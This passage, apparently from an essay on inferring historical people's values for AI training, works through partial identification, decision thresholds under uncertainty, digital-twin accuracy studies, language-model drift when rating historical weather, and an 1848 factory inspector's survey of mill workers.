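Even the range of 14% to 86% depends on substantial assumptions. If each of the 400 texts is evidence only about its own author, the range widens to 1.2% to 97.2%. Modern polls also give very wide ranges by this standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded, so without further assumptions his support could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%.

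Assumptions about the silent workers narrow the mill town's range:

| Assumption about the other nine tenths of workers | Support for shorter hours in the town |
|---|---|
| None | 14% to 86% |
| They were no keener on shorter hours than the letter writers | 14% to 64.5% |
| Their support was within 20 points of the letter writers' 70% | 50% to 79% |
| Both of the above | 50% to 64.5% |
| They felt exactly as the letter writers did | 64.5% |

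Reweighting makes the assumption in the table's last row. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, as the table does. Readers who accept the 20-point limit can then conclude that about half the town or more wanted shorter hours, and those who reject it can see the range without it.

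It is hard to know whether 20 points is a reasonable limit. Pollsters can compare old polls with election results, and Dominitz and Manski suggest that they also follow up people who did not respond, but nobody can follow up the silent workers of the 1840s. More details about the letter writers, such as age and religion, do not solve the problem either. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that matching respondents and non-respondents on such details makes it more plausible that they are alike, but Dominitz and Manski reply that there is no general reason to expect this. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) goes further, calling weighting and filling in missing answers "useless" against non-response bias when pollsters know nothing about non-respondents' preferences.

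A different kind of record, such as a ballot, can reduce uncertainty that more letters cannot. Suppose three quarters of the workers at one mill voted, and 60% of those voters chose shorter hours. Then between 45% and 70% of all the mill's workers supported shorter hours, whatever the non-voters thought. If the mill was typical, support across the town was between 44.5% and 64.5%. A researcher can partly check whether it was typical by comparing its wages and hours with those of neighbouring mills.

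When several sources each give a range for the same group, the true figure must lie inside every range. Manski describes three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the patients are alike, the rate is between 50% and 60%. The two wider ranges set these limits, so a researcher should not discard a source just because its range is wide.

A range of 14% to 86% is useful because it shows that the evidence doesn't settle whether most of the town agreed. Some statisticians have thought such ranges too wide to be useful, including William Cochran by 1977, though he had helped to develop a similar approach in the 1950s. Dominitz and Manski also warn against ignoring credible information, which here would mean reporting 14% to 86% even after finding the ballot.

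Dominitz and Manski found that machine-learning researchers usually assume that missing data resemble the data they have, and often fill the gaps with artificial values. These values add no evidence, and neither would simulated mill workers. More capable models could help by finding an overlooked ballot or a better argument for one of the assumptions.

### Ways to carry doubt forward

The simplest way to record doubt is as a single probability, such as 75% for reading A. This is easy to update and use in a calculation, but it does not show whether the number came from a dozen good sources or one researcher's hunch.

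Another option is to keep every reading that fits the evidence, without assigning them probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do this for reward functions. Each piece of feedback rules out some candidates. They choose the answer whose largest possible error across the remaining candidates is smallest, and use that error to measure how uninformative the feedback was. Most existing methods instead pick one of the remaining candidates arbitrarily and treat it as the truth.

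Suppose the evidence shows only that the weaver would have given up between nothing and two shillings a week for a ten-hour day. The safest estimate is one shilling, which can be wrong by at most one shilling. If she once refused a ten-hour job that paid 18 pence less, the upper limit falls to 18 pence, the estimate to nine pence, and the largest error to nine pence.

The safest estimate may not match any of the candidate readings. If the evidence of what a woman wanted fits only "nothing" and "two shillings", one shilling is still the safest estimate, even though no evidence suggests she wanted that amount. A project can use it to limit how wrong it could be, but should not publish it as what she wanted.

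Developers can also train a model to produce a distribution of scores instead of a single score. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that the most common method is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This catches some errors, but if every model is trained on the same 400 texts, they may all give similar scores that reflect the owners' view of the workers.

Other methods try to learn how much people differ from each other, but they face the same identification problem. If 60% of choices favour A over B, perhaps 60% of workers always chose A, or perhaps every worker was torn and chose A 60% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that infinitely many mixtures of people would produce the same comparisons, so it aims only for a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the overall proportions. That set could be good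 enough for training a chatbot, but its members can't be assumed to represent real groups of workers.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in models that give each answer an average score and a spread. If choices depend on the gap between two averages divided by the spread, doubling both the gap and the spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper resolves this with rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad", which can come from another AI model. For the weaver, the labels would come from a modern judge, so they would resolve the ambiguity by adding present-day opinions.

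A system also has to turn a distribution over readings into behaviour. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system to pursue each plausible goal in proportion to its weight, and finds that this makes training more robust to noisy rewards. If reading A has a probability of 75% and reading B 25%, such a system would follow A three quarters of the time. This is a good way to show a user both readings over many conversations. For a single decision it is worse than always following A, because it is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time instead of 75%.

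When the people it is learning from can no longer be consulted, a project should usually keep the different readings of their values with the evidence for each, and add probabilities where it can defend them. It can then calculate an average later without losing the individual readings, which cannot be recovered from the average.

### When a reading is good enough to act on

Suppose the weavers' society left a fund to help later mill workers on the terms its own members would have chosen. The trustees are considering a scheme that shortens shifts and cuts pay. If reading A is right, the scheme gains B. If it is wrong, the scheme loses C, because it takes wages that the members wanted protected. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. With probability p that A is right, the scheme is worthwhile on average if

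p × B > (1 − p) × C

which means that p must exceed C / (B + C).

If B is 1 and C is 5, the bar is 5/6, or 83%. Reading A, at 75%, falls short, and acting on it would lose 0.5 on average. If B and C were equal, the bar would be 50% and the same reading would pass. Unlike courts' "clear and convincing" standard, which stays the same from case to case, this bar depends on the stakes. It can also show when more evidence is worth getting. For example, approval from a stand-in as accurate as a typical surrogate would raise reading A to 86%, just enough to pass.

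The people who estimate the probability p should not also choose the stakes B and C. Manski similarly has society decide what counts as a good outcome and researchers decide what might be true. The trustees should set both stakes before they learn p, because otherwise they could easily shrink C until a favourite scheme passed.

The rule requires a probability that the trustees trust. If they do not have one, they could choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what an action achieves and the best anyone could have achieved in the same circumstances. The table assumes that the trustees can run the scheme at any size and that gains and losses would change in proportion to its size.

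| Choice | Result if A is right | Result if A is wrong | Worst regret | Average result at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the whole fund | +1 | −5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Spend a sixth of it | +0.17 | −0.83 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Spend nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Spending a sixth has the smallest worst-case regret. Manski explains the appeal of such a split as not putting all one's eggs in one basket. A small scheme would also let living workers say what they think of it. Under maximin, a more pessimistic rule, the trustees would judge each choice only by its worst result, so they would spend nothing even if the possible gain were a thousand times the possible loss.

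Minimising regret ignores all evidence short of certainty. If the trustees became 99% sure of reading A, the rule would still have them spend only a sixth of the fund, although spending all of it would gain 0.94 on average.

They can avoid this by combining the two methods. Suppose they trust the evidence only enough to say that p lies between 60% and 90%. The full scheme's average result is then between −1.4 and +0.4, and they minimise their worst-case regret by spending 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.4), or 22%, of the fund. If better evidence raised the bottom of the range above 83%, they would spend the whole fund.

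None of this protects a project from the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. They cite a proof that if every goal is possible, any course of action could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Regret is a useful guide only with assumptions that rule out the perverse weaver.

### Letting the past warn but not decide

One proposal is that past voices may raise a warning but may not, on their own, authorise an irreversible act. The threshold rule explains most of this asymmetry. Suppose the trustees plan to demolish the society's old meeting hall, and a letter suggests that its members wanted it kept. A three-month pause means a loss of 0.5 in either case, but prevents a loss of 5 if that reading is right. Pausing therefore gains 4.5 if the reading is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. The threshold is 0.5 / (4.5 + 0.5), or 10%, so even an unlikely reading can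 justify a pause. Now suppose a letter suggests that the members wanted the hall demolished. If demolition would gain 1 if the reading is right and lose 50 if it is wrong, the threshold is 50 / (1 + 50), or about 98%.

The condition that past voices may not authorise such an act "on their own" applies in addition to the arithmetic. A probability of 98% based only on old letters would depend on assumptions nobody can confirm, so the trustees should doubt it. They should also require support from people who can still answer, such as the workers who would use the hall.

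The proposal is too broad, however. Families cremate people every day to honor their wishes, and this is proper even though it is irreversible. Franz Kafka's instruction to burn his unpublished manuscripts, which his friend Max Brod published instead, is a harder case. The proposal would have allowed Brod to refuse to burn them, but he could have respected more of Kafka's wish by sealing them for a long period. The proposal should therefore apply to acts that mainly affect other people, and leave room for clear instructions about a person's own body or papers.

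Critics could object that warnings can have the same effect as a veto. One warning only delays a decision until someone has answered it, but a long enough series of warnings blocks the decision altogether. A large archive contains objections to almost anything, so it could produce such a series even against a good decision, as slaveholders' letters could have done against abolition.

That example also shows how to limit the power. Every month of delay would have been terrible for the people still enslaved. If a pause does 4 units of harm instead of 0.5, and still prevents 5 when the warning is right, then the warning must be more than 80% likely to be right to justify pausing, up from 10%. If the pause does more than 5 units of harm, no warning can justify it. A project should count the harm of delay to those who bear it. It should also require each warning to give a reason that living people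 can check, set a deadline for the answer, refuse to hear the same objection twice, and leave the decision to the living.

These limits answer most of the objection, but the rule still favours leaving things as they are. That is a disadvantage when doing nothing also causes permanent harm. For example, a worker whose lungs are failing cannot wait for a historian's report. In such cases neither acting nor waiting can be undone, so a warning should not automatically cause a pause.

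### Keeping a reading open

A reading that a project leaves open to revision needs a record that someone else could use years later. For the weaver's letter, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and purpose | Would she have accepted lower pay for a shorter day? Needed for the society's fund |
| Sources | Page image, the version of the transcription, the mill's wage book, and a list of searches that found nothing |
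| Readings kept | A, 67.5%; B (shorter hours only at the same pay), 22.5%; neither, 10% |
| Readings rejected | That she was refusing the owner's bonus for a thirteenth hour, because his offer appeared after her letter |
| Assumptions | She chose sensibly; no editor cut a sentence about wages |
| Decision | Bar of 83% not met; fund not spent |
| Reasons to reopen | Minutes of a wage dispute, family letters, a corrected date, or a change in the stakes |
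| Review date | December 2031, or earlier if new evidence appears |

The 10% for "neither" covers interpretations that nobody has thought of yet. Perhaps the weaver cared most about choosing when she worked. A project that makes no such allowance will be too confident in both A and B. Dominitz and Manski point out that probabilities must add up to one, so giving some probability to a new possibility leaves less for the old ones. Here, A falls from 75% to 67.5% and B from 25% to 22.5%.

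The record should include rejected readings because the reasons for rejecting them may turn out to be wrong. In this example, the project dismissed the bonus as an explanation because of a date. If an archivist finds that the owner had posted the same offer on the mill gate a month earlier, the bonus becomes a possible explanation again, and a reviewer can see at once which conclusion depended on the mistake.

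New evidence may also change the odds between the readings the project kept. Suppose someone finds minutes in which the weaver speaks against a pay cut, and such minutes are six times as likely to exist if reading B is right as if reading A is. The odds of A against B then fall from 3:1 to 1:2. The reviewer needs to know which sources produced the original odds, or the project may count the same evidence twice.

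If nobody has objected by the review date, the project should leave the probabilities unchanged. It should also list every decision and model that used the interpretation, so that it can apply any correction to the chatbots trained on the old version.

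## Testing the method on people who can still answer

Based on the weaver's record, reading A (shorter hours even at lower pay) has a probability of 67.5%. That figure is useful only if readings given about that probability are right about two thirds of the time, and the weaver cannot tell us whether this one is right. A project can measure its accuracy by applying the same method to cases where someone knows the answer. It should write down its answers before seeing the true ones, and compare its score with that of someone who guesses without reading anything.

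### Living authors

A project could recruit people who have written to newspapers about their work. The system would use each person's letters to predict whether they would give up pay for more free time, with a confidence level for each prediction. Researchers would then ask each person the same question. They should share the system's interpretation only after the person answers, because people may accept any plausible description of themselves. They should also repeat the question a few weeks later, since people do not always agree with their own earlier answers.

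Studies of digital twins come close to this design. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and the twins predicted those answers. Two weeks later the participants answered again, to show how consistent they were.

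The best-known result from 2024, a score of 85%, is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. A later version of the study, which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers right | Relative to people's own consistency | Progress from guessing to consistency |
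|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A headline could therefore accurately report the best twins' score as 73%, 92% or 67%. The 67% figure is the most informative for a project meant to measure what reading someone's words adds, because a guesser already scores 75% on the relative scale.

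The self-written paragraph was the study's closest equivalent to the weaver's letter, and it was almost worthless, partly because the paragraphs were general descriptions, whereas her letter is about working hours. Length seems to matter less than coverage. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, the twins still got 67.1% of the answers right. The interviewer had asked about a wide range of subjects and followed up on the replies, which nobody can do with a letter.

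Other studies report a similar spread of figures. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans, got about 72% of answers right, or 88% relative to the participants' consistency. The results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) sound far less encouraging. Twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information, and the average correlation between their answers and people's was just 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

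These results are compatible because a twin, like the relatives who predicted stroke patients' choices, can be right most of the time and still capture little of how one person differs from another.

The problem also appears when models are given people's own writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to predict people's personality scores from text they had written. Many predictions stayed close to the population's typical scores or the model's own default, so average error could be low even when the model had learned little about the individual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Researchers who want to know what the weaver herself claimed should therefore report results separately for people with unusual views, for whom the typical answer is wrong.

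Accuracy on opinions may not carry over to choices with something at stake. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. Interviews and surveys did not help the twins predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Their predictions also overstated how much people would pursue their own earnings. Giving up wages for her evenings would have been a choice with something at stake for the weaver, so a project should test its method on living people who have faced one like it, such as workers who accepted or refused a shorter week at lower pay.

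### Periods with letters and opinion polls

A method can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population. In Park and colleagues' study, even the best-informed twins varied less than people do, and their opinions correlated more strongly with political ideology (0.38 on average, compared with 0.26 among the people). A project that studies a whole population therefore needs to test its estimates against population polls.

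Britain in the 1940s would be a good test case. Mass-Observation, a research organisation founded in 1937, collected diaries from hundreds of volunteers, and Gallup's British affiliate polled the public in the same years. Researchers could hide the polls, estimate public opinion from the diaries, and then compare the two. If the diary estimates consistently overstated support for policies by about ten points, the researchers could subtract ten points from their estimates for other questions, and use polls they had not yet looked at to check whether this helped.

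Models can already match some modern surveys fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews. Across 400 pairs of a question and a group, its answers were an average distance of 0.061 from the real ones, so about 6% of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match. It also got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. But its training had included surveys from the same families. On new questions its distance was 0.047, and two rival systems came closer, at 0.037 and 0.033.

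These results on recent opinion show that a model can come close to a poll without reading anything the respondents wrote. A test on the 1940s should therefore also run the same model without the diaries. Otherwise, a modern model that had seen Gallup's published results in training might seem to understand the diarists. A historical language model whose training data ends before the polls avoids this problem, though Talkie did little better than chance when Yakura and colleagues compared its opinions with old polls.

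Early pollsters usually let interviewers choose whom to question within broad quotas, so when diaries and polls differ, the error may be in the polls. A correction that works for the 1940s may also fail for the 1840s, when a smaller and less typical part of the population could write.

### Old weather reports

Old documents can be hard to interpret even when the subject has nothing to do with values. Weather is a useful test case because climatologists can check it independently. They have long converted descriptions in chronicles and diaries into a temperature index running from −3 for a very cold month to +3 for a very warm one. They calibrated the method on periods that have both documents and instrument readings.

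Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, asked six language models for the index of 702 passages, mostly German, from 1500 to 2000. As the passages became more recent, all six models' errors shifted from too cold towards too warm, by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the sixteenth century a third of a point too cold on average and the early twentieth century a full point too warm. According to the paper's subtitle, language models "overestimate historical warmth", but this is true mainly of the passages from after 1800. Every model erred on the cold side for earlier centuries.

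The drift is small compared with the models' other mistakes, since the year of a passage explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in their errors. It is still serious for anyone comparing centuries, because it would make the climate seem to have warmed more than it did. Correlation, the most common measure of success, does not reveal it. Gemini's answers and those of a simple method based on word frequencies both had a correlation of 0.32 with the true index, but Gemini's average error was 1.72 points, against 0.90 for the simple method.

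Creanga and Dinu chose their passages differently before and after 1900, which might have produced a false trend. But the ratings from all six models also became warmer within the pre-1900 passages, by 0.6 to 1.0 points from the sixteenth century to the late nineteenth, even though Creanga and Dinu drew equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months from each of those periods.

The cause of the drift is less certain. When Creanga and Dinu removed years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the passages, the drift hardly changed in the four models they retested. They conclude that the models were applying present-day expectations rather than working out each passage's date. But expecting today's climate in every passage would push every century in the same direction, not make the error grow with time. The models may instead have recognised older passages from their spelling and vocabulary,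 which had not been removed, and assumed that earlier centuries were colder. Creanga and Dinu also suggest that words such as "severe" may have changed meaning when applied to frost.

Any of these could distort readings of values. If a model associates 1600 with harsher views than 1900, it might rate the same remark as harsher when the spelling is older, which would exaggerate moral change. Underwood and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in models that imitate writing from the past. A project can test for this by modernising the spelling in half of its letters and checking whether the readings change.

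Training a model on old text does not reliably fix the problem. One small model trained only on historical German did no better than chance at predicting the temperature index. Showing Gemini three correctly scored passages similar to the one it was scoring helped more. It reduced Gemini's average error to 1.44, which was still well above the error from counting words.

### What mill workers told the factory inspector

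Occasionally, someone checked a claim about what people wanted by asking them while they were still alive. Leonard Horner, the government's factory inspector for Lancashire, did this in 1848, the year the ten-hour limit for women and young people took effect. Mill owners were campaigning against the limit and said that the workers opposed it too. Horner and his sub-inspectors went into the mills and asked the workers whether they did.

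Marx reports in *Capital Volume One* that about 70% of the workers questioned wanted a ten-hour working day, a much smaller share wanted eleven hours, and hardly any wanted twelve. According to *A History of Factory Legislation*, by B. L. Hutchins and Amy Harrison, the 70% wanted ten hours "even though it might involve a reduction in wages".

Some of them had already had their pay cut. Marx quotes the inspectors on men who had earned ten shillings a week. Their employers first cut a shilling because trade was bad, then another one shilling and sixpence when the day was shortened from twelve hours to ten. The second cut took a sixth of the remaining nine shillings, the same proportion as the cut in hours. Many of them still said they would rather work ten hours, which matches reading A even with the loss of pay.

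The owners produced about half a dozen petitions in which workers complained of the new law, but one man who signed told the inspectors that his employer would have dismissed him for refusing. Owners also had adult men work twelve to fifteen hours and presented this as proof of what workers wanted. Most of these men said that they would "much prefer working ten hours for less wages", but that others would take their jobs if they refused the longer day. A system that learned from the petitions, or from the hours in a wage book, would have reached the opposite conclusion from Horner's.

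His survey needs source criticism as well:

- **The numbers.** Both books give a total of 10,270 adult men, but Marx spreads them over 181 factories and Hutchins and Harrison over ten. Marx must be closer, because Hutchins and Harrison's own figures for Manchester work out at about 230 workers of all kinds per mill. Even so, 10,270 interviews would have been a huge task for a handful of inspectors, and the total may include men who worked in the mills but never spoke to them. Hutchins and Harrison cite Horner's report but also use Marx, so the two accounts may not be independent.
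- **The questioner.** Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, describes a man who was convinced that factories needed regulation and who used his official reports to argue for it, against Home Office rules. Workers who knew his opinions may have told him what he hoped to hear. But they were also at risk of offending their employers, and after a two-year slump many were in debt and had good reason to want longer hours.
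- **The people he left out.** The figure covers men in one county, and the weaver was a woman. Workers elsewhere had other worries. Hansard's *Factories Bill*, the record of a Commons debate in 1850, includes petitions from workers in Hawick and Innerleithen, in southern Scotland, against a bill to end the relay system. They feared that a third of the relay workers would lose their jobs. Their employers petitioned against the bill too, so the workers may not have been entirely free to disagree.

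The match with the invented mill town, where 70% of workers' letters favoured shorter hours, is a coincidence and not evidence for anything. Horner's result is more useful for checking the assumption, made in some of the earlier examples, that workers were evenly split between A and B. A was probably the majority view among Lancashire men in 1848. The share willing to give up some pay for some free time may have been well above 70%, because those who chose eleven hours over twelve would presumably have lost some pay too.

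A project could test its system against the survey by collecting letters that Lancashire mill men wrote in 1847 and 1848 and estimating from them how many men would have accepted ten hours at lower pay. An estimate of 90% would suggest that the men who wrote letters were keener on a ten-hour day than the rest, or that the system was misreading them. An estimate near 70% would be encouraging, but two errors can cancel out, so the project should also check a sample of the individual readings.

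### Correcting the confidence

Recalibration means replacing the confidence a system states with the accuracy it achieves. Suppose a system makes 300 readings of living authors, who then say which are right. These figures are invented:

| Confidence the system stated | Readings | Number right | Confidence to use from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 75% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

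When this system assigns 90% confidence to a reading of a dead author, the project should claim at most 70%. If the same system produced the weaver's 67.5%, the midpoint of 60% and 75%, the confidence in her reading would fall to about 58%.

The correction can change a decision. The trustees of the weavers' society fund had a bar of 83% for their scheme. With the same stakes, the scheme would gain 0.4 on average at 90% but lose 0.8 at 70%.

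With only 100 readings in each row, the 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a high-stakes project should test more authors. It should also recalibrate separately for different kinds of text, because a system could read 80% of plain letters correctly but only 40% of ironic ones. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a system that gave everyone the most common answer in Park and colleagues' survey, with 59% confidence, would be almost perfectly calibrated while using no information about any individual.

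### Why the dead are probably harder to read

Language models are trained mostly on recent text, which covers a living author's vocabulary and circumstances much better than the weaver's. A living author can also supply complete letters, whereas editors, archivists and scanning software have all affected what remains of the weaver's. Developers also have fewer ways to improve a system for interpreting her values. Park and colleagues got their best survey result, 75.2%, by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions, but few people were surveyed in the 1840s.

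A project can reduce the difference by making the test on living authors harder. It could give the system only one letter from each author, add the errors a poor scan would produce, and withhold any biography. It can't easily imitate 180 years of change in the language, so the tests on old polls and weather reports are still necessary.

Some of the dead may still be easier to interpret than most of the living. Charles Darwin left thousands of letters, while a volunteer in a study may supply a dozen posts. A historian often knows what a dead person did next, such as joining a strike, and can use this to check what an earlier letter meant. People also argued publicly about the ten-hour day in the 1840s, so more evidence survives of their views on it than on questions few people considered. Living authors are also imperfect judges. If they deny an accurate reading because it embarrasses them,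 the test will count that reading as an error and underestimate the method's accuracy.

Researchers who want to claim more than 70% for a particular dead author should first show that their system can predict evidence from that author's life. They could hide some of the author's papers from the system, such as minutes that show how she voted at a meeting, and see how often its predictions match them.
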